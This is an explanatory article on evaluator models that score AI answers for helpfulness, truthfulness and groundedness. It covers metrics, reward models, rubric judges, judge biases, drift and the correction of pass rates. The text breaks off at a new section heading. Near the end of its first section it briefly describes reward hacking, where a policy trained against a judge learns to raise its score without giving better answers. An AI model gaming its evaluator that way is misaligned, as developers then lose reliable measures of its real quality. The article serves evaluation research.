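# Evaluator models and self-play judges for scoring answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and groundedness

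## What the three qualities mean and how answers are scored

An evaluator model, or judge, is a language model (or a classifier built on one) that scores or compares another model's answers. Developers use judges to rank models, to catch bad answers before users see them, and to provide a training signal for new models. Judges are attractive mainly because they save human labour, as automatic scoring did long before language models could do it. Lin's *ROUGE*, which describes a package of word-overlap measures for summaries, put the labour needed for even a simple manual evaluation at one large summarisation contest at more than 3,000 hours.

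### Helpfulness, truthfulness and groundedness

Helpfulness is how well an answer does what the user asked for. Truthfulness is whether the answer's claims are correct about the world. Groundedness is whether the documents supplied with the question support those claims. Many systems supply these documents by searching a company's files or the web and adding what they find to the model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

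An answer can have any of these qualities without the others. Suppose a user asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and the supplied document gives the year as 1931, when the bridge actually opened on 19 March 1932. The answer "1932" is true but ungrounded, because nothing in the document supports it, while "1931" is grounded but false. "It opened long ago" is true and grounded, but it hardly helps a user who wanted a year.

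A user who can't check the date would probably rate "1931" as helpful, so helpfulness ratings are not a reliable measure of truth. The best reply is arguably "the document has 1931, but the bridge opened in 1932", though it fails a strict groundedness check because the correction comes from outside the document. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives two similar cases. If a model's documents cover only Australia's population and large cities, its answer that Canberra is the capital is correct but ungrounded. A model that repeats a document's claim that water boils at 100°C at every altitude is grounded but wrong, since water boils near 70°C at the top of Everest.

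Groundedness has the most precise definition of the three. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) counts a sentence s as grounded in a passage P if an ordinary listener would agree to "According to P, s". The sentence must first make sense on its own, so "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports that sentence, even though the listener has to work out his age by subtraction.

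Groundedness allows some inference, but it is hard to say how much. Running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films support a total of 558 minutes for the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy only if the listener already knows that those films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues list such cases as hard to assess. They also do not judge whether a sentence is factual, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate measure.

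Published work does not keep to this vocabulary. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses "truthfulness" for agreement with either the world or the context, and "factuality" for agreement with the world alone. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of Google benchmarks, uses "factuality" for both kinds of agreement. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) told human raters to mark answers as faithful or unfaithful by comparing them with reference answers, even outdated ones. A score's name is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the rater compared the answer with.

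Evaluators must also choose how strictly to score a long answer. In the document-based part of their benchmark, Cheng and colleagues ask for one verdict on the whole answer, and a single unsupported claim fails it. That rule favours answers with almost no content. In one of their examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue, which is fully grounded but gives no specific reasons. They therefore added a second check that disqualifies answers that do not properly address the request, so the groundedness score in effect also measures some helpfulness.

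### Fixed rules

A heuristic scorer is a fixed rule that scores an answer without judgement. Most of these rules compare the answer with a reference answer, one that people have accepted as correct or good.

Exact match, the simplest method, gives 1 if the answer is identical to any reference answer and 0 otherwise. In *SQuAD* (2016), a collection of more than 100,000 reading questions about Wikipedia articles, the comparison ignores punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". If the reference is "1932", then "1932." scores 1 and "It opened in 1932" scores 0. Malin and colleagues note the complaint that exact match is too strict, and describe a looser rule, lexical match, which requires only that the answer contain the reference. Lexical match accepts "It opened in 1932", but it also accepts the wrong answer "It opened in 1931, not 1932".

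Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats the answer and the reference as bags of words, ignoring order, and combines two fractions:

- precision P = shared words ÷ words in the answer
- recall R = shared words ÷ words in the reference
- F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If the answer is "It opened in 1932" and the reference is "1932", precision is 1/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.4. If a question has several references, the best match counts. People do not get full marks on these measures either. *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against other people's and reports 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

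BLEU comes from machine translation and looks at short runs of words as well as single ones. For each run length n up to some limit N, let pₙ be the share of the answer's n-word runs that also occur in a reference, with no run earning credit more often than it occurs there. Then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BP is a penalty for brevity. It equals 1 if the answer is longer than the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the answer. For example, if the answer is "It opened in 1931", the reference is "It opened in 1932" and N = 2, then three of the four words and two of the three word pairs match. The lengths are equal, so BP is 1 and BLEU is √(3/4 × 2/3), or about 0.71. BLEU suits long texts better than single sentences. With the usual limit of N = 4, this answer would score zero because its only four-word sequence does not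 match.

ROUGE-L, one of the measures in Lin's package, uses the longest common subsequence (LCS): the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and an answer of n words,

- R = LCS ÷ m
- P = LCS ÷ n
- F = (1 + β²)RP ÷ (R + β²P)

A larger β gives recall more weight, and β = 1 treats the two equally. Lin gives an example with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" shares three words with it in order and scores 0.75, while "the gunman kill police" shares two and scores 0.5. The ranking is right, but 0.5 is a high score for a sentence that reverses who killed whom.

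The bridge answers show the trouble more plainly. With "It opened in 1932" as the only reference, and BLEU limited to single words and pairs, the scores are:

| Answer | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| It opened long ago | 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| It opened in 1931 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

All three overlap measures rank the false answer highest and the correct year lowest, largely because of the reference used. If "1932" alone is the reference, the false sentence scores zero on every measure. If both versions are listed as references, the bare year scores 1 on exact match, token F1 and ROUGE-L, but the false sentence still scores 0.75 on F1 and ROUGE-L. Overlap measures give every word the same weight, but here a single word determines whether the answer is correct. They work best when the reference is short and there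 are few ways to phrase it.

Format checks need no reference. One prompt in the *FACTS Leaderboard* requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points each, which a short program can count. An answer whose four sections have 3, 3, 3 and 2 bullets scores 0 under an all-or-nothing rule, or 3/4 with partial credit. The program counts bullets more reliably than any judge, but it doesn't check whether the content is true. The user in that prompt asked which famous economists the document mentions, and an answer listing invented economists would pass if each section had three bullets.

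### Forms of evaluator model

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function. It takes an instruction along with one answer, a pair of answers or a longer list, and returns a judgement, with or without a written explanation. The instruction always includes the original question and the kind of judgement wanted. It may also include a reference answer or a rubric, a written list of criteria for the judge to check one by one.

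*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt for scoring a single answer: rate the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, write out the reasoning, then give a whole number. The number is convenient but combines qualities that the bridge example separates. A clear, direct but false "1931" might well get the same score as a vague but true "it opened long ago", and a reader couldn't tell why from the scores alone.

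When comparing two answers, the judge only has to pick the better one and doesn't have to decide what a score of 7 means. Comparison also introduces a new source of error, because models tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt. Chen and colleagues therefore run every pair in both orders and average the results. A preference pair is two answers to one question with a label for the better one. These pairs are the usual training data for a reward model, a judge that outputs a single number. Training raises the preferred answer's number above the other's.

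The judge's input matters as much as its output. A reference-free judge gets only the question and the answer, so its verdict on the bridge question can be no more reliable than what it learned about the date in training. A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether two texts agree, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends references for factual tasks where the judge's knowledge may be unreliable. A groundedness judge gets the supplied document instead, and on the bridge question it should pass "1931" and fail "1932". A judge can also use a rubric. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues had people list the essential facts for each question, and a judge checks how many of them the answer covers.

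Judges also give their verdicts in different forms. For short factual questions, the judge in the *FACTS Leaderboard* labels an answer correct, incorrect, not attempted or unknown. The "not attempted" label matters for truthfulness because "I don't know" makes no false claim about the world but doesn't answer the question. Malin and colleagues try both a five-point scale and a yes-or-no verdict that they adjust by the probability the model assigns to it. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a scorer that compares the answer with the reference twice, in different orders, and gives 0, 2 or 4 points each time. It divides each score by 4 and averages the results, so a 4 and a 2 give 0.75.

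Some commercial tools go beyond scoring. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* returns either a grounded-or-ungrounded result or an explanation of what is unsupported, and it can also rewrite the answer to match the source. In Microsoft's example, the tool changes the date of the Battle of Hastings from 1065 to 1066 because the source gives 1066. If the source were the faulty bridge document, the tool should change the right date, 1932, to the wrong one, 1931. The corrections are only as accurate as the source, and Microsoft advises customers to make sure that their sources are accurate.

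Judges also produce training data, often through self-play, a term borrowed from game-playing programs that improve by playing against copies of themselves. Here it means training in which copies of a model, or one model in different roles, produce the tasks, answers or verdicts. In a simple case, the policy, which is the model in training, writes several answers to a question. A judge picks the best and the worst, and the policy learns from that pair. The judge may be the same model with a different prompt. Because no person labels the answers or checks the verdicts, training passes the judge's mistakes on to the next version of the model.

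### How researchers test a judge

To test a judge, researchers collect human verdicts on a set of answers, run the judge on the same set and compare the results. The obvious measure is agreement, the share of answers on which the judge and people give the same verdict, but a useless judge can score high on it. If people call 80 of 100 answers good, a judge that calls every answer good agrees with them 80% of the time.

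Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would give:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and people gave their verdicts independently, each accepting and rejecting at their usual rates. For the judge that accepts everything, Pₑ is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8, the same as Pₒ, so kappa is 0. Suppose a second judge accepts 72 of the 80 good answers and rejects 12 of the 20 bad ones, so it agrees with people on 84 answers. It accepts 80 answers in all (72 good, 8 bad), so Pₑ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.16 ÷ 0.32 = 0.5. The second judge's verdicts give a fair amount of information about which answers are good and the first judge's give none, but their raw agreement differs by only four percentage points.

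Two more measures directly reflect how the judge handles bad answers. The false-positive rate is the share of bad answers that the judge accepts. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for good and bad answers, so the rarer class counts as much as the other.

| | Accepts everything | Accepts 72 good, rejects 12 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 80% | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.5 |
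| False-positive rate | 100% | 40% |
| F1 on good answers | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| F1 on bad answers | 0 | 0.60 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

The choice of measure changes which judge looks best. Cheng and colleagues tested candidate groundedness judges on 320 answers with human ratings. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human ratings most often, 80.9% of the time, but its macro-F1 was only 56.9. Its precision and recall imply that it accepted 58 of the 68 bad answers. GPT-5, with a revised prompt, agreed with the ratings 71.6% of the time but accepted only 22 of the bad answers. Its macro-F1 was 65.2, and it became one of the benchmark's two judges.

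Kappa also has a weakness, since it changes with the mix of good and bad answers. If the judge that is right on 90% of good answers and 60% of bad ones scores a batch with only 5 bad answers in 100, its kappa falls from 0.5 to about 0.29, while its false-positive rate stays at 40%. This makes kappas from different test sets hard to compare.

Correlation, another common measure, does not detect when a judge scores consistently too high or too low. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points lower than people do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores rise and fall with theirs, so the correlation is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45. People also disagree with each other, and a judge can't fairly be expected to agree with them more than they agree among themselves. In the same work, three experts scored each of 1,994 answers against a reference, and the average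 kappa between two experts was 0.801. That task was fairly well defined and the raters were trained, so there is no reason to expect as much agreement on whether an answer was helpful.

Researchers hold three views on automatic scoring. The first is that evaluator models can stand in for human raters, since they can handle paraphrase and open-ended questions, which word matching cannot. The second goes further and holds that judges can improve through self-play, without new human labels. The third is that fixed rules should decide wherever they can, because a rule takes little compute, gives the same result every time and is unaffected by a confident tone. Supporters of these views disagree about which scorer agrees better with people on the same answers, and about whether a scorer's verdicts stay reliable once a policy is trained to earn good ones. A policy may learn to raise its score without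 giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. This can happen even with a judge that agrees well with people, because the 40% of bad answers it wrongly accepts may be the ones the policy learns to write.

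## Models as raters of helpfulness

Most of what people ask a language model has no single right answer. MT-Bench, a set of open-ended test questions, includes a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, which thousands of different texts would satisfy. A fixed rule therefore has almost nothing to compare an answer with. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) rejected BLEU and ROUGE as ineffective for such questions. People can rate the answers, but they are slow and expensive. They also disagree with each other about what is helpful, so a model could replace them without matching every verdict.

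### Comparing two answers

The simplest judge is a general-purpose model prompted to pick the better of two answers or declare a tie. Zheng and colleagues run it twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and count a win only if the same answer wins both runs. If the first-placed answer wins each time, the judge is choosing by position, so they record a tie. For large test sets, they suggest running the judge only once per pair, with the answers in random order, so that a preference for first place helps both of the models being compared about equally.

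*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested how often GPT-4 agrees with people about which of two answers is better. Six models answered MT-Bench's 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. The people cast about 3,000 votes. On the first part of the questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human vote 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, agreement falls to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random votes. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time, excluding ties.

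These results are dated, since GPT-4 is a 2023 model, but people still cite them as proof that model judges match human raters. The 85% agreement figure covers only 859 of 1,343 votes, because it excludes human ties and every pair on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. It also averages over easy and hard comparisons. Agreement was close to 100% when two models differed widely in quality and about 70% when they were closely matched. The lower figure is the relevant one for a developer comparing this week's version of a model with last week's.

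A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it sides with the majority more often than a single person does. If each person independently departs from the majority view on 10.6% of questions, two people agree 81% of the time. To agree with individuals 85% of the time, a judge must then side with the majority on about 94% of questions, compared with 89% for a single person. A majority vote of three people would match the majority view on about 97%. On these assumptions, GPT-4 could replace one rater but not a panel of three, and only for clear-cut votes.

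When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's judgement. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things they had missed, but fluent explanations can persuade people even when the explanations are wrong. This experiment can't distinguish between these two causes.

A judge can instead score each answer alone. Ten answers to one question then need ten runs, whereas comparing every pair takes 45 runs, or 90 if each pair is judged in both orders. GPT-4's single scores agreed with people 85% of the time when ties were excluded, but only 60% when they were included, because GPT-4 gave the same score to many answers that people could tell apart.

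### Reward models

Running a large model twice per pair gets expensive when a developer has millions of answers to score. A reward model avoids this by giving each answer a single number. The usual rule for training one on preference pairs comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for predicting who wins a contest. Let r₁ be the score of the answer that the rater preferred and r₂ the score of the other. Then

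P(rater prefers the first answer) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂)

Equal scores give a probability of 1/2 and a loss of 0.69. The loss shrinks towards zero as the preferred answer's score rises above the other answer's, and grows if the preferred answer scores lower.

Suppose an untrained model gives the preferred answer a score of r₁ = 1.0 and the other answer r₂ = 1.5. The gap is −0.5, so the model gives the rater's actual choice a probability of 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. For small changes, the loss falls by 0.62 per unit increase in r₁ or decrease in r₂. With a step size of 0.5, r₁ rises to 1.31 and r₂ drops to 1.19. The preferred answer now scores higher, the probability is 0.53 and the loss is 0.63. A real training step changes the network's weights rather than the two scores, so it also changes the scores of similar answers to other questions, which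 is how the model generalises beyond its training pairs. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect on training, because at a gap of 4 the loss falls by only 0.02 per unit.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A score of 3 has no meaning by itself, and a developer who wants a pass mark has to set one using labelled answers. Each label records which answer the rater chose but not why. If raters tend to choose answers with headings and bullet points, the model learns to give such answers higher scores.

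RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, checks for bias toward style by varying the style of right and wrong answers. In its hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces a comparison in which one widely used model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, picks the right answer in 88.9% of easy pairs but 42.1% of hard ones, which is worse than chance (50%). The best model in the comparison scores 97.6% and 93.5%, with 8 billion parameters rather than 27 billion. Its developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs, so the bias looks more like a fault in the training data than a limit of the method.

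### Rubric judges

A rubric judge scores an answer against criteria written in advance. The best-known example is HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each question, each worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one criterion that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The judge, GPT-4.1, decides for each criterion in turn whether the answer meets it. The answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum possible.

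If a question has criteria worth 7, 5 and −8 points, the maximum score is 12. An answer that meets only the first criterion gets 7/12, or 0.58. An answer that meets both positive criteria but also contains the dangerous advice worth −8 gets 4/12, or 0.33. The physicians decided how serious the error is when they set the points, so the judge only has to check whether the text contains a particular statement. That is much easier than judging how good a medical answer is.

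Agnoli and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4.1, on 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded. Its macro-F1 against the physicians was 0.707, while the physicians' against each other was 0.681. This replicates what HealthBench's developers had found. Although 0.707 is modest in absolute terms, a hospital that replaced GPT-4.1 with one more physician would not get more consistent grades, and it would have to pay for a large number of them, since this study alone involved 41,180 criteria.

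Separate criteria also make the result easier to interpret. The study graded the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. They earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% on accuracy criteria and 21.6% on completeness. A single helpfulness rating would have hidden that omissions were a bigger problem than errors.

Rubric judges do well in law too. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview agreed most closely with legal experts (kappa 0.726), followed by GPT-5.4 (0.715). The benchmark still uses GPT-5.4 because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly balance (1 to 1.3), whereas Gemini and Claude wrongly rejected more than three times as often as they wrongly accepted. The balance matters because an answer passes only if the judge finds that it meets every criterion. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect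 answer to a ten-item rubric passes only about 60% of the time.

Developers can upset that balance just by rewording the prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested a basic, a short and a long prompt on several current models. On its "near-agreement" subset, GPT-5.6 Terra made 31 errors with the basic prompt, 71% of them too lenient, and 78 with the long prompt, 28% of them too lenient. That works out at 22 bad answers wrongly accepted with each prompt, while the number of good answers wrongly rejected rose from 9 to 56. DeepSeek V4 Pro's errors rose similarly, from 23 to 76. But Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash made slightly fewer errors with the long prompt than with the basic one, so these results don't support a general rule about prompt length.

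### How agreement varies with the task

A judge that works for health advice may fail elsewhere. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already rated. They gave 11 models the human raters' own instructions where these existed and compared the verdicts. For GPT-4o, the strongest model overall, kappa ranged from 0.84 to −0.24:

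| What the raters judged | GPT-4o's kappa | One rater with the pooled raters |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instruction | 0.84 | not available |
| The same, with deliberately misleading pairs | 0.58 | not available |
| Whether a summary is consistent with its source | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of replies in a conversation about a topic | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | −0.24 | 0.27 |

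The last column shows roughly how much agreement was possible. On safety, people hardly agreed with each other, so no judge could have matched them well, and the low agreement is mostly a problem with the question. A negative kappa is still remarkable, since it means less agreement than chance would give. People did agree on the conversation replies, but GPT-4o's verdicts were almost unrelated to theirs, which is a problem with the judge. A developer who sees only the kappa can't tell which problem it reflects.

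Two other patterns in JUDGE-BENCH count against replacing human raters with models. On graded scales, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, though they call this speculative. Models also agreed more closely with people about human writing than about machine writing, which is what most judges have to score. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help.

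Those are 2024 models, and judges have improved greatly since. *JudgeBench* (2024), a different test despite the similar name, consists of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. In that paper, GPT-4o with a widely used judging prompt chose correctly 56.6% of the time, barely better than chance. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 "decision models", fast judges that return a choice without writing out their reasoning, and the best scored 84.6% in November 2026. With a reference answer in the prompt, 11 of the 14 scored above 90%, about the same as Anthropic's much slower Opus, at 94.7%.

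The same 14 models scored between 57.3% and 87.0% on RewardBench 2. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), that benchmark has 1,865 cases on factuality, focus, maths, precise instructions, safety and ties, and in most of them the judge must pick the one good answer out of four. Random guessing would score about 25% on those cases, so 87% is a strong result.

Neither benchmark directly measures helpfulness as users experience it. A judge can do well on JudgeBench by solving the problem itself and checking which answer matches, but that method doesn't work for a travel blog post. Results also depend heavily on the test. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one strong commercial judge scored from 61.5% to 86.8% on different public benchmarks. Capable judges can take over a lot of human rating, but a developer first has to check the judge against some human labels on each new task.

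### Order, length and a judge's own answers

Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of verdicts. A bias doesn't, and a policy trained against the judge can learn to exploit it.

To test whether the order of answers affects a judge's verdict, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases and favoured the first answer in 30.0%. Claude-v1 was consistent in only 23.8% and favoured the first answer in 75.0%. The test exaggerates the problem because even people would struggle to choose between many of these pairs. The problem persists, though. On one benchmark in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, a judge that compares numerical representations of texts scored 58.1% by giving the same response every time.

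Averaging the two orders cancels out any constant bonus for the answer shown first. If a judge gives answer A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 55%. This takes twice as many judgments. Averaging also can't add information that the judgments lack, so if a judge always picks the first answer, every comparison ends in a tie.

**Length.** Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each one with a reworded copy of its list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. But GPT-4's successor, GPT-4 Turbo, still favored longer answers in ordinary use. It is the judge for AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard that compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*,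 Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be as detailed as possible, and its new answers won 64.3% of comparisons with its standard ones. When they told it to be concise, its answers won 22.9%.

Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from three terms and then deletes one of them:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(quality + length + difficulty)

- quality = θₘ − θ_b, a constant for the model minus one for the baseline
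- length = φ × tanh(difference in length ÷ its standard deviation)
- difficulty = (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ, which allows some instructions to suit one model better than the other

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Because the tanh flattens out, the second 1,000 extra words matter less than the first 1,000. After fitting the constants to the judge's verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose that, on a typical instruction, the quality and difficulty terms add up to −0.5 and the length term is 0.9. The raw win rate is then σ(0.4), or 60%, and the corrected one is σ(−0.5), or 38%.

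After this correction, the baseline's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the improvement fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). An older version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, climbed 20 places. A developer could exploit the correction by truncating a model's weak answers, so that the regression attributes their poor results to length. To prevent this, the regression includes a small penalty on large values of φ.

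Length-controlled win rates still have some length bias. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 to write to a requested length, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on the length requested. A longer answer is also sometimes better because the user wanted detail, and the regression removes that advantage along with the one from padding.

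**A judge's own answers.** Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, but they had too little data to be sure of a bias. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer 500 hard prompts and judge one another. The win rate of glm-4-flash was 0.18 when the other models judged it and 0.34 when it judged itself, which is 90% higher. GPT-4o's was 0.42 when the others judged it and 0.26 when it judged itself, which is 38% lower. The percentages make the two gaps look different in size, but both are 16 percentage points. The gaps don't prove that either model misjudged itself, because the other judges could be wrong.

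The usual remedy for self-preference is to add judges from other model families. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), for example, uses a panel of diverse models instead of one large judge. Zhang and colleagues add a small network that measures how closely each answer resembles what the judge would have written, and adjusts how much the judge's verdict changes the models' ratings. They train the network without human labels, to bring each judge closer to the average of all ten. On 100 new prompts, self-preference ranged from −21% to +56% before the adjustment and from −15% to +4% after it, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. They acknowledge that if all the judges favor long answers, their average will too. A panel reduces self-preference because each judge favors a different model, but it does much less to reduce a bias that the judges share.

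Self-preference may also be weaker when the judge has a rubric. *Legal Research Bench* reports no leniency towards models from the judge's own provider. Each judge agreed least with the experts on those models, but this is weaker evidence against leniency than it seems, because the disagreement could come from scoring too generously or too severely.

### Judge drift

A judge that passes all these checks can still get worse, even if nobody changes it. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) define judge drift as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human standard as the cases it scores change. For example, a shop might test its judge on chatbot conversations about deliveries, then recall a product, after which the chatbot spends a month dealing with angry customers. The judge is the same, but the shop hasn't tested it on conversations like these.

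Kleinkop and colleagues staged such a change with 500 turns from German and English shopping conversations, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. At set points, a stronger model used the human ratings so far to revise the judge's prompt. After turn 214, the mix of human scores changed abruptly. In one setup, where the stronger model rewrote the scoring rubric for a judge based on GPT-5.4-nano, the typical error rose from 0.37 points before the change to 0.66 just after it. The revised prompt went from 58% better than the original to 12% worse. Further revisions brought the error down to 0.52 by the end. The earlier revisions had probably fitted the prompt too closely to the early cases, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

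Revising the prompt as soon as errors rose worked better than revising it on a fixed schedule. The error over the whole stream was 0.47 with a trigger based on the latest 20 ratings, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. But the trigger only works if someone keeps rating a share of the conversations. In the experiment, these ratings were immediate and correct, whereas a real shop would get them late and some would be wrong.

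New versions of the model under test can have the same effect as new users. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines whether a judge's error rate changes from one version of an AI agent to the next. One of its commercial judges, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 of 8,750 cases, so the main analysis used only the other three judges.

### Correcting a reported pass rate

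Suppose a judge accepts 60% of a model's answers. That doesn't mean 60% are good, because the judge accepts some bad answers and rejects some good ones. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that it accepts, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects (1 minus the false-positive rate). The observed pass rate is therefore

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

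and solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.5 accepts 60% of answers, the formula estimates that (0.6 + 0.5 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 25%, are good. Given 100 answers of which 25 are good, this judge would on average accept 22.5 of the good ones and 37.5 of the 75 bad ones, for a total of 60.

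This judge accepts 90% of good answers and half of bad ones, so a perfect model would score 90% and a model that never gave a good answer would score 50%. A real improvement of 10 points raises the score by only 4. The raw score is too high for most models, but it is too low when more than 83% of the answers are good, because the judge then rejects more good answers than it accepts bad ones.

The correction needs people to rate a sample of answers that the judge has also rated, with enough good and bad ones to estimate both rates. "True" then means only what those people would say. Sampling error in the estimates carries over into the corrected result. In the example, 100 labelled good answers and 100 labelled bad ones would leave a 95% interval from about 6% to 44%, even with an unlimited test set. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so extra labels should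 go mainly to bad answers. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first to find out which kind needs more labels.

A developer might then reasonably question whether the judge is useful. If the same people rated 200 random answers from the model, the interval would run from about 19% to 31%. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 85% on both for its corrected score to be more precise than direct human rating with the same number of labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval's easier comparisons.

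The correction still works if the share of good answers changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Judge drift can change both, and so can scoring a different model's answers. Fiedler (2026) found the latter in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and because that number was small, it magnified the judge's unequal treatment of the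 two models.

Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts from the pass rate that people gave a labelled sample of the model's own answers, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's pass rates on the full test and on that sample. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets worse, and a useless judge leaves the human figure unchanged. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, three times the true gap. Fiedler advises measuring the judge's error rates on every model in a comparison before trusting any correction, which takes some of the human labour the judge was supposed to save.

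## Models as graders of truthfulness

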